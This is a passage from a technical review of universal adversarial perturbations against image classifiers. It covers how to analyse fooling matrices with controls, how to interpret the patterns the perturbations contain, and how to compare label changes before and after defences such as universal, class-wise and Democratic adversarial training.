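A follow-up by Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues (2021), *Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks*, compares the 2019 attack with an earlier method that uses a generative network to make universal perturbations. For each label pair, they stopped training the generator when its leakage reached that of their attack. Under the same l-infinity limit, the generator's average success rates ranged from 58% to 65%, compared with 71% to 86% for their attack. Without matched leakage, a method could look stronger simply because it changed the labels of more images from other classes.

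### Which cells remain informative

Each design determines some cells of its own fooling matrix in advance:

| Design | Cells the loss raises | Cells the loss lowers | Cells that remain informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| CD-UAP for class i | Diagonal cells of the spared rows | Fᵢᵢ | The rest of row i; label changes in the spared rows |
| Source i to target j | Fᵢⱼ and the diagonal cells of the spared rows | The rest of row i | The size of Fᵢⱼ compared with other pairs; which rows leak into column j |

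A high value of Fᵢⱼ is not evidence of a link when the loss rewards that exact label change. Akhtar and colleagues got networks to classify between 78% and 90% of lifeboat images as great white sharks, depending on the network, with perturbations within the l-infinity limit. Two of the networks that Benz and colleagues tested classified 94% and 86% of photocopier images as castles. Most pairs look vulnerable when a perturbation is optimised for them, so the test needs to check whether the suspected pair is more vulnerable than comparable ones.

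Both groups report only the average leakage over the other rows, but how it varies between those rows could also be informative. If a perturbation for turning dogs into cats also turned foxes into cats but had no effect on trucks, it would probably be exploiting something that dogs and foxes have in common.

### Comparing a pair with its controls

For the suspected change from "dog" to "cat", a researcher would compute at least these perturbations:

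- the suspected pair, dog to cat
- its reverse, cat to dog
- controls with the same source, such as dog to truck and dog to ship
- controls with the same target, such as truck to cat and ship to cat

Success on new images, at the same norm, then separates several explanations:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Dog to cat succeeds more often than both kinds of control | A link specific to this pair |
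| Every perturbation aimed at "cat" succeeds about equally often | "Cat" is an easy target |
| Every perturbation made for dogs succeeds about equally often | Dogs are easy to fool |
| Dog to cat and cat to dog both beat their own controls | A link in both directions, as similarity would predict |

An equal norm is not enough to make the comparison fair. Benz and colleagues varied α, the weight on sparing other classes, and found that it can decide the outcome:

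| Weight α | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 leakage | ImageNet success | ImageNet leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.0% | 68.4% | 98.0% | 60.6% |
| 0.5 | 90.1% | 37.8% | 94.0% | 31.5% |
| 1 | 84.6% | 28.0% | 94.0% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 70.8% | 15.3% | 90.0% | 9.0% |
| 10 | 29.4% | 5.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Success also depends on the amount of training data. On CIFAR-10, it dropped from 83.2% to 46.7% with 50 images per class instead of 1,000. All the perturbations in a comparison therefore need the same weight, margin, number of training images and number of steps. The same weight can still produce different leakage for different pairs, so it is better to try several weights and compare success at equal leakage.

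The sparing term also changes what the test measures. Suppose the source is one breed of dog and the target is "wolf". It may be very easy to push the classifier from that breed to "wolf", but it will be hard to do so without affecting similar breeds. A low success rate would then reflect the resemblance between breeds, not strong resistance to the change. Repeating the comparison without the sparing term, at a small norm, would reveal this.

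The norm has to be small enough for some perturbations to fail. On ImageNet, Benz and colleagues found that success rose steeply between l-infinity limits of 2.5 and 10 and levelled off at around 90%. Two of their CIFAR-10 pairs, frog to cat and ship to cat, share a target, so one can serve as a control for the other. With a version of the loss that kept only the target term and the sparing term, the classifier labelled 89.4% of frogs and 90.0% of ships as cats, with leakage of 34.4% and 35.3%. Frogs were therefore no easier to turn into cats than ships were, even though frogs and cats are both animals. But these tests used a limit of 15, where both rates may have reached the ceiling, so a difference could still appear at a limit of 4 or 5.

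An alternative is to fix the success rate and compare the norms needed to reach it, which avoids the ceiling altogether.

Sample size also limits the test. With ImageNet's 50 validation images per class, a success rate of 80% has a standard error of almost 6 percentage points. To detect a true difference between 70% and 80% four times out of five, a researcher needs about 290 images for each rate, assuming separate sets of images and the usual 5% significance level. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, which is enough. Another advantage of controls with the same source is that the researcher can try both perturbations on the same images and count those on which only one succeeds. As with untargeted matrices, the researcher should also compute each perturbation several times.

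### An example with five vehicles

Akhtar and colleagues published a table that comes close to this design, although they built it for another purpose. They removed the norm limit and let the algorithm run on MobileNet-V2, a small convolutional network, until 95% of the training images from a source class received the target label. These are the l2 norms of the resulting perturbations, averaged over three runs:

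| Source | To space shuttle | To locomotive | To airship | To school bus | To lifeboat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space shuttle | – | 4,364 | 4,118 | 4,679 | 5,039 |
| Steam locomotive | 5,407 | – | 4,955 | 5,845 | 5,680 |
| Airship | 3,586 | 3,993 | – | 3,930 | 3,938 |
| School bus | 7,449 | 6,323 | 6,587 | – | 5,977 |
| Lifeboat | 5,290 | 5,173 | 5,122 | 5,691 | – |

A useful comparison needs at least four of these cells. Changing school buses to lifeboats takes a perturbation with a norm 1,472 lower than changing them to space shuttles. For locomotives, the norm is 273 higher for lifeboats than for space shuttles. If only the target mattered, the two differences would be equal, so the particular pairing of source and target must also matter. We can't tell from four cells whether buses are unusually close to lifeboats or unusually far from space shuttles.

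Fitting a source effect and a target effect to all 20 cells helps answer that. Together, the two effects explain 91% of the variation, most of which comes from the source. Relative to the overall average of 5,157, leaving "airship" takes 1,372 less and leaving "school bus" takes 1,489 more, while the target effects all lie between −305 and +251. Turning buses into lifeboats takes 714 less than the fit predicts, and turning them into shuttles takes 670 more. Both gaps are several times the variation between runs. Neither gap appears in the reverse direction, where the differences from the fit are +110 and −155, so symmetric similarity does not explain either gap well.

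Akhtar and colleagues point out how much the perturbation norms for A to B and B to A differ. The norm for turning a bus into an airship is 2,657 larger than for the reverse, but the source and target effects alone predict a difference of 2,305, so an asymmetry this large is not by itself evidence about the pair.

They suggest that "airship" occupies a compact region of image space, whose images are easy to move together, and that "school bus" occupies a flat, widely spread one. The norms are weak evidence for these shapes. A widely spread region should be easy to enter, yet "school bus" has the highest target effect of the five. The photographs could also explain the source effects. Airships usually appear against empty sky, and classifiers tend to be easy to fool on smooth images, whereas a school bus can fill much of the frame with a distinctive colour. The algorithm also adds steps until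 it reaches 95% rather than minimising the norm, so a large norm may partly reflect an inefficient path.

During these runs, Akhtar and colleagues also recorded the most common label among the source images at each step, excluding the source label. Before the images reached the target label, they were mostly classified as other kinds of transport, except when the target was "school bus". Akhtar and colleagues take this as a sign that the regions of related classes lie close together. But all five sources and all five targets were vehicles. Runs from vehicles to animals or food would show whether the intermediate labels depend on the source, the target or both.

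### Targets that are hard to reach from any source

The choice of target mattered little among the five vehicles, but it can matter enormously. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* tests universal perturbations computed on a CLIP network and then added to images given to other classifiers. The success rates pool all source classes. For five CIFAR-100 targets, they were:

| Target | ResNets | Vision transformers |
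|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 95.3% | 97.4% |
| Tiger | 87.0% | 95.2% |
| Motorcycle | 82.4% | 90.2% |
| Cup | 65.3% | 97.9% |
| Road | 14.6% | 93.1% |

Suppose a researcher suspects a link from "bridge" to "road" on a ResNet, and this method turns 15% of bridges into roads. Only 14.6% of images of any kind become roads, so the low rate reflects how hard "road" is to reach as a target rather than anything specific to bridges. A rate of 40% for bridges would be strong evidence for a link, even though a perturbation can turn 95% of images into bicycles.

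The target effect also has to be measured on the network under test, since "road" is an easy target for transformers. According to the paper, hard targets are classes that the classifier recognises by features an adversarial pattern can't easily reproduce, such as colours or smooth, low-frequency content. The method may also be partly responsible, because CLIP may represent roads differently from a ResNet, and a perturbation computed directly on the ResNet could work much better. The l-infinity limit was 32, about twice that of the source-to-target studies, so the rates themselves are not comparable.

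Similar labels can make a target seem harder to reach than it is. Averaged over seven kinds of network, perturbations aimed at "Labrador retriever" succeeded on only 23.0% of ImageNet images, compared with 69.7% for "hen". But "Labrador retriever" had one of the five highest logits for 63.4% of images. ImageNet has many dog breeds, so many of these perturbed images may have been classified as another breed. Counting only exact hits on the target would miss this, so the target's rank is worth recording too.

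### What the visible patterns show

Source-to-target perturbations sometimes contain recognisable shapes. When Akhtar and colleagues removed the norm limit and let the algorithm reach 100% success on test images, a perturbation for making the classifier label German shepherds as ostriches showed repeated ostrich-like features. More runs gave different patterns with the same kind of features.

In 2021, Akhtar and colleagues used such patterns to dispute the claim that ordinary networks see images very differently from people. Other researchers had based that claim on finding recognisable features in perturbations for networks trained to resist attacks, but not in perturbations for ordinary networks. Akhtar and colleagues argued that perturbations for a single image are poor evidence, because they mix information about the network with details of that image. A perturbation that has to push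 many images to one label should show more clearly what the network associates with that label.

To bring this out, they changed the algorithm so that it pushes images of every class towards the target. A refinement step keeps the parts of the pattern that the network's convolutional layers respond to most strongly, multiplies them by five and erases the rest. For VGG-16, this produced clear pictures of objects such as nails, without using any images of the target class. Other networks also gave these patterns the intended label with high confidence. That is better evidence than the pictures alone, because it doesn't depend on a person knowing what to look for.

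Still, the pictures are weaker evidence about ordinary universal perturbations than they seem. The refinement deletes much of the original pattern, and the deleted parts may also help to fool the network. The ostrich-like features appeared without a norm limit, which leaves an optimiser free to draw an object outright. Results are less clear with the usual limits. Zhang and colleagues describe their CD-UAP patterns for VGG networks as looking like random noise, and those for ResNets as structured but not interpretable by people. Their perturbations had no target label, which may account for part of the difference. Akhtar and colleagues chose VGG-16 for their examples because its patterns are the clearest, and acknowledge that regularities are harder to see for more complex networks.

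Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) argue in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations are Not Bugs, They are Features* that universal perturbations act as features in their own right. They base this on logit correlations like those for the "sea lion" perturbation. On this view, a pattern can push the network strongly toward "ostrich" even if people can't see an ostrich in it.

For a suspected label pair, the main difficulty is that the pattern's visible features belong to the target. An ostrich in the pattern shows what the network associates with ostriches, but not why German shepherds would be easier to turn into ostriches than other animals. Comparing patterns with the same target and different sources is more useful. Akhtar and colleagues found that the target's features become more pronounced as the source and target look less alike. This suggests that for a similar pair, the optimisation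 can reuse what the source images already contain and has less to add. However, they judged how pronounced the features were by eye. A stricter test would be to show people the patterns without their labels, ask them to pick the target from a list, and compare their accuracy for similar and dissimilar pairs.

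## Comparing matrices before and after a defence

Most defences against universal perturbations retrain a classifier so that it keeps its clean labels when someone adds such a pattern. Researchers usually judge the result by the fooling rate or by accuracy, and neither figure shows which label changes remain. Suppose that two defences each lower the fooling rate of the earlier four-label classifier from 55% to 25%:

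| Defence | Clean label | cat | dog | truck | ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | cat | 64 | 27 | 2 | 7 |
| A | dog | 5 | 93 | 0 | 2 |
| A | truck | 1 | 22 | 68 | 9 |
| A | ship | 1 | 19 | 5 | 75 |
| B | cat | 64 | 4 | 3 | 29 |
| B | dog | 10 | 77 | 1 | 12 |
| B | truck | 1 | 3 | 65 | 31 |
| B | ship | 2 | 2 | 2 | 94 |

Defence A reduces the number of fooled images, but 68 of the remaining 100 become "dog", the same share as before the defence. With defence B, only nine fooled images become "dog" and 72 become "ship", so "ship" has replaced "dog" as the dominant label. Defence B also makes the classifier easier to fool on images of dogs, since 23 of them now change label, compared with 15 before.

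With either defence, the perturbation still changes the label from "dog" to "cat" more often than the quasi-independence model predicts. In the original matrix, ten dog images were classified as "cat", compared with a predicted 3.4. The count is five with defence A, compared with a predicted 1.6, and ten with defence B, compared with a predicted 4.0.

*Uncovering and Understanding FPR Manipulation Attack in Industrial IoT Networks* (2026) compares confusion matrices for network traffic classifiers before and after adversarial training. One classifier switched from one wrong label to another for an "uploading" attack. It labelled half the attack's samples as SQL injection before retraining and more than half as password attacks afterwards.

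### How to make the comparison

1. Compute a new perturbation against the defended classifier, using the same algorithm, size limit, number of training images and number of steps as for the original.
2. Run both classifiers on the same held-out images, each with its own perturbation, and build a matrix for each.
3. Compare the diagonals row by row to see which classes have become harder or easier to fool.
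4. Compare the column totals, leaving out the diagonal, to see whether a dominant label has weakened or another has replaced it.
5. Fit the quasi-independence model to each matrix and compare the cells that are well above their predictions.
6. Repeat the whole comparison with several perturbations for each classifier.

The new perturbation is essential because a network can learn to withstand one pattern and remain vulnerable to others. The old perturbation is still worth trying, but it only tests whether the defence works against that one pattern.

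Even if both matrices are built from the same images, their "cat" rows may contain different pictures, because the defended classifier labels some clean images differently from the original classifier. Keeping only the images that both classifiers label the same way when clean solves this, but leaves fewer images.

Computing several perturbations for each classifier makes it less likely that a chance difference will be mistaken for an effect of the defence. The dominant label can change from one perturbation to the next on an unchanged network, as it did in the speech experiments, so one matrix from before the defence and one from after it could differ greatly even if the defence did nothing. Suppose a researcher computes five perturbations for each classifier, and a cell is larger in all five original matrices than in any of the five defended ones. The probability of this happening by chance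 is 1 in 252. With two perturbations for each classifier, it would be 1 in 6.

Retraining alone can also change a network's errors, so a useful control is a copy of the original network given the same amount of extra training on clean images only.

If a defence works well, few images change label and the off-diagonal cells are nearly empty. The researcher can then enlarge the perturbation applied to the defended classifier until it fools that classifier as often as the original one fools the undefended classifier, and compare the columns again. This tests whether the pattern of label changes is different, whereas comparing at equal perturbation size measures protection. Adversarial training can also make boundaries less linear, as Gupta and colleagues found on MNIST, so a constant shift in the logits may describe one matrix better than the other.

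### Fine-tuning on a fixed set of perturbations

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried the most direct defence on VGG-F, a small convolutional network. They computed ten universal perturbations and trained the network for five more passes through the training set. Each training image had a 50% chance of receiving one of the ten perturbations, scaled to the smallest strength that fooled the network on that image.

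They then computed a new perturbation against the fine-tuned network with the usual l-infinity limit of 10. The fooling rate was 76.2%, down from 93.7%. They computed ten more perturbations against this network and fine-tuned it again, but the fooling rate rose to 80.0%. Further rounds did not bring it below 76.2%.

The rise from 76.2% to 80.0% is too large to be sampling error over 50,000 images. It could still reflect differences between individual perturbations, so it is weak evidence that the second round made the network worse.

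"Universal adversarial perturbations" includes a graph of label changes for GoogLeNet without a defence, but not for the fine-tuned VGG-F. Each round of fine-tuning may have stopped the ten known patterns from pushing images to their dominant labels, while new patterns could still push images to other labels, as with defence B. The network may equally have kept the same dominant labels and resisted them slightly more often. The fooling rates fit both explanations, but a matrix after each round would distinguish them.

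Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, suggest that such defences fail because the network overfits to a fixed set of perturbations. They reran this defence on CIFAR-10 and found that ordinary adversarial training, which perturbs each training image separately, gave a better combination of clean accuracy and resistance. Ordinary adversarial training also took 189 seconds per epoch, compared with 3,118 for the defence.

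### Universal adversarial training

To avoid a fixed set, Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, change the perturbation throughout training. They look for network weights w that solve

min over w, max over ‖v‖ ≤ ε, of the average of L(w, x + v),

where L is the training loss and v is one perturbation for all images. For each small batch of images, the algorithm

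1. adds the current v to every image and updates the weights to lower the loss,
2. computes how the loss changes with v and moves each number in v by ε in the direction that raises the loss,
3. cuts v back to the size limit and keeps it for the next batch.

The algorithm never computes a perturbation from scratch, so training takes only about twice as long as usual. A faster version updates the weights and v from the same gradient calculation, which adds almost no training time.

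Shafahi and colleagues then computed new perturbations against the trained networks. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8, an ordinary Wide ResNet (a ResNet with more channels per layer) had an accuracy of 95.2% on clean images and 9.2% under attack. After universal adversarial training, the figures were 93.5% and 91.8%. The version of the training that needs less computation gave the same clean accuracy but only 86.1% under attack. Clean accuracy fell more on ImageNet, where AlexNet's dropped from 56.4% to 49.5% while its accuracy under attack rose from 3.9% to 42.0%.

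Shafahi and colleagues reported accuracy because the fooling rate also counts mistakes that the perturbation corrects. But they published no adversarial labels, and accuracy alone does not show which labels the classifier wrongly assigns. AlexNet's remaining errors could be spread over hundreds of labels or concentrated in a new dominant label.

#### One perturbation for each class

A single shared perturbation gives the network little variety to learn from, and it affects some classes more than others. Benz and colleagues therefore keep a separate perturbation for each class. In every batch, they add each class's perturbation to the images with that true label, so images of cats get the "cat" perturbation. They compute the gradients for the weights and all the perturbations together, then adjust the weights to lower the loss and the perturbations to raise it. Finally, they clip each perturbation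 to the size limit.

These are their results for a Wide ResNet with a limit of 8. "Attacked" means accuracy under a single universal perturbation:

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 attacked | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2% | 20.2% | 81.9% | 5.4% |
| Adversarial, separate perturbation per image | 86.8% | 86.1% | 60.5% | 59.8% |
| Universal adversarial | 94.4% | 89.8% | 76.0% | 71.8% |
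| Class-wise universal adversarial | 94.9% | 94.8% | 77.1% | 74.0% |

The class-wise version has the highest accuracy under attack on both datasets and loses less clean accuracy than the other two defences. On a ResNet-18, it raised accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 to 93.0%, from 88.5% with universal adversarial training, while clean accuracy stayed nearly the same. The improvement may be smaller than it appears in the table, because Benz and colleagues had to reimplement the earlier method. Compared with the 91.8% that Shafahi and colleagues published, the gain on CIFAR-10 is three percentage points instead of five.

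Accuracy also became more even across classes. After universal adversarial training, the ResNet-18 was weakest on "bird", "cat", "deer" and "dog". The class-wise version improved accuracy on these four considerably, although they remained among the weakest.

Benz and colleagues published accuracy for each class but not which labels changed to which. The four weak classes are all animals, so the network may confuse them with one another, or the perturbation may change them all to some other label, such as "frog". "Bird" was probably the dominant label on the undefended network, so its weakness here is a hint that the dominant label changed, but only a matrix could confirm this.

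The results for the defended networks also cover only a single universal perturbation, not the stronger class-wise ones. A label pair might reappear if an attacker optimised a pattern for one class.

### Do dominant labels disappear?

Mummadi and colleagues published a direct comparison of column totals. Their shared adversarial training divides each batch into small groups and computes one perturbation per group. A perturbation that must fool 32 images at once is closer to a universal one than a perturbation made for a single image, and computing it takes no longer than computing a separate perturbation for each image.

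In a test on 200 ImageNet classes, a universal perturbation needed an l-infinity size of 8.4 to make the original Wide ResNet misclassify 75% of the images. After the network was trained with groups of 32, the required size rose to 25.6, while clean accuracy fell from 77.6% to 72.7%.

The 2019 supplement to *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* shows which labels the networks assigned under universal perturbations. The perturbations are larger for the more robust networks so that all the networks have about the same error rate, which makes this close to a comparison at equal fooling rates. The original network assigned its most common label to roughly 6,000 of the 10,000 validation images, while the network that needed a perturbation of size 25.6 assigned its most common label to fewer than 2,000.

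This is good evidence that adversarial training can weaken a dominant label instead of only making it harder to reach, but the effect was uneven. Among the networks trained with groups of 32, one trained with a limit of 6 gave its most common label to roughly 4,000 of 10,000 images, about twice as many as one trained with a limit of 2. That label would probably still pass the one-third threshold for dominance. Each histogram comes from one perturbation, so the difference between the two networks may be due to chance.

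The histograms give column totals without clean labels, so they show that the errors spread over more labels but not whether particular pairs persisted after the defence. Pairs hidden by a dominant column may become visible as that column shrinks, so a cell that grows after a defence is not necessarily a new weakness.

### Democratic Training

Sun and colleagues do not use universal perturbations in their defence. Instead, Democratic Training imitates the drop in entropy that targeted ones cause in a network's deep layers, and teaches the network to resist it:

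1. For each clean training image, a procedure makes small changes that lower the entropy of a late layer, within a size limit.
2. The algorithm computes the classification loss on the changed image, L(changed), and on the original, L(clean).
3. It updates the network to lower αL(changed) + (1 − α)L(clean), where α sets the balance between resistance and clean accuracy.

The method needs at most 5% of the training data and no information about the attacker's target. On the seven networks they tested, it took 19 minutes on average and lowered clean accuracy by about two percentage points. They used eight targeted perturbations per network, and the success rate is the share of images from other classes that received the target label:

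| Network and images | Before | After, old perturbations | After, new perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 71.4% | 0.2% | 11.5% |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 70.1% | 7.7% | 28.8% |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 58.4% | 0.4% | 5.8% |
| MobileNet, sign language | 99.7% | 0.4% | 17.4% |
| ShuffleNetV2, Caltech101 objects | 84.2% | 1.8% | 40.9% |
| ResNet-50, satellite images | 78.4% | 4.8% | 36.9% |
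| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 93.3% | 3.1% | – |

The main reported result, a fall in average success from 79.4% to 2.8%, was measured with the old perturbations. New perturbations, computed with full access to the repaired networks, had an average success of 23.6% on the six networks tested. The defence still removes most of the attack's success, but testing with the old perturbations makes it look far more effective than it is.

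The comparison also depends on the choice of attack. On the original ImageNet ResNet-50, another attack, sPGD, was weaker than the main one, with a success rate of 59.4%. Against the repaired network, new sPGD perturbations had a success rate of 16.5%, compared with 11.5% for the main attack.

#### An attacker who knows about the entropy

Sun and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows how the defence works and adds a term to the optimisation to control the entropy. On the original ResNet-50, one such attack succeeded 75.9% of the time with an entropy of 7.07, close to the 7.1 for clean images. After the repair, none of these attacks succeeded on more than 1% of images. The defence therefore also works against perturbations that do not lower the entropy, which suggests the drop in entropy is not the whole explanation.

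Sun and colleagues probably computed the entropy-aware perturbations for this test on the original network, not the repaired one. With the weight of the entropy term set to zero, the attack is the same as the main one, yet its success rate after the repair was 0.1%, far below the 11.5% for new perturbations. An attacker who had the repaired network and used the entropy term could do better, but they report no such test.

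#### Which label changes remain

Sun and colleagues report averages over target labels rather than results for each label pair. Each success rate covers only one column of a fooling matrix. On the repaired ResNet-50, new perturbations lowered accuracy from about 71% to 48.0% but gave only 11.5% of images the target label. At least 11% of all images must therefore have changed from the correct label to a wrong one other than the target.

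For untargeted perturbations, the defence reduced the average fooling rate from 90.7% to 30.0%, though the rate was still 55.9% on VGG-19. These perturbations also seem to have been computed on the original networks, so new ones computed against the defence would probably fool more images. The results do not include the labels that the fooled images received, so the remaining 30% could be scattered across many labels or concentrated in one dominant label that survived the defence.

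### Defences that use confusion between classes

Several defences from 2025 and 2026 measure which classes a network confuses under attack, but they compute a separate perturbation for each image, so their results may not hold for universal perturbations. Mummadi and colleagues compared two defended networks that label every pixel of a street scene. Ordinary adversarial training protected better against perturbations made for one image, while shared adversarial training protected better against universal ones.

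*Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* includes a confusion matrix for a ResNet-18 after ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Under attack, the network was 71.9% accurate on ships but 21.2% accurate on cats, and errors were most common among cats, dogs, birds, deer and frogs. Similar classes can still be confused after a defence, even when average resistance improves.

Jin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization*, train a network to reduce the largest singular value of its confusion matrix under attack, with the diagonal set to zero. They prove that this value helps limit the error rate of the worst class. It also rises when errors concentrate on a dominant label. Suppose there are ten labels and an attack makes the network misclassify 30% of each label's images. If the errors are spread evenly, the largest singular value is 0.3.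 If the misclassified images from nine labels all go to the tenth, it is 0.9. But if the labels form five pairs that swap 30% of their images, it is 0.3 again, so this measure cannot distinguish strong label pairs from scattered errors.

Jin and colleagues also found that the weakest class on the training images may not be the weakest on the test images. Giving extra weight to classes that do badly in training can widen this mismatch. This is another reason to build both matrices from images that neither the defence nor the attack has used.

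Zhao, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing for Long-Tailed Adversarial Training*, act on individual label pairs. They work with collections in which some classes have far more images than others. During training, they regularly attack the network and give each change from class i to class j a score:

score = share of i misclassified as j × √(nⱼ / n_max) × closeness of i and j,

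where nⱼ is the number of training images in class j, n_max is the number in the largest class, and closeness comes from the network's internal responses. For each class, they keep the changes with the highest scores and penalise the network unless the correct logit leads the wrong one by a set margin.

On an unbalanced version of CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was 26.3% with ordinary adversarial training and 35.3% with the full method. On the rare classes, it rose from 13.2% to 27.9%. These gains also include the effect of giving weak classes more weight, and the accuracy figures do not show whether the attack can still exploit the selected label pairs.

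The score starts from the raw share of errors, so a dominant label, one that draws errors from every class, will score highly in many rows. The class-size factor strengthens this effect when the dominant label is also a common class. Zhao and colleagues may therefore be penalising the dominant label's column more than particular pairs. Replacing the raw share with the excess over a quasi-independence prediction would target the penalty at specific pairs.
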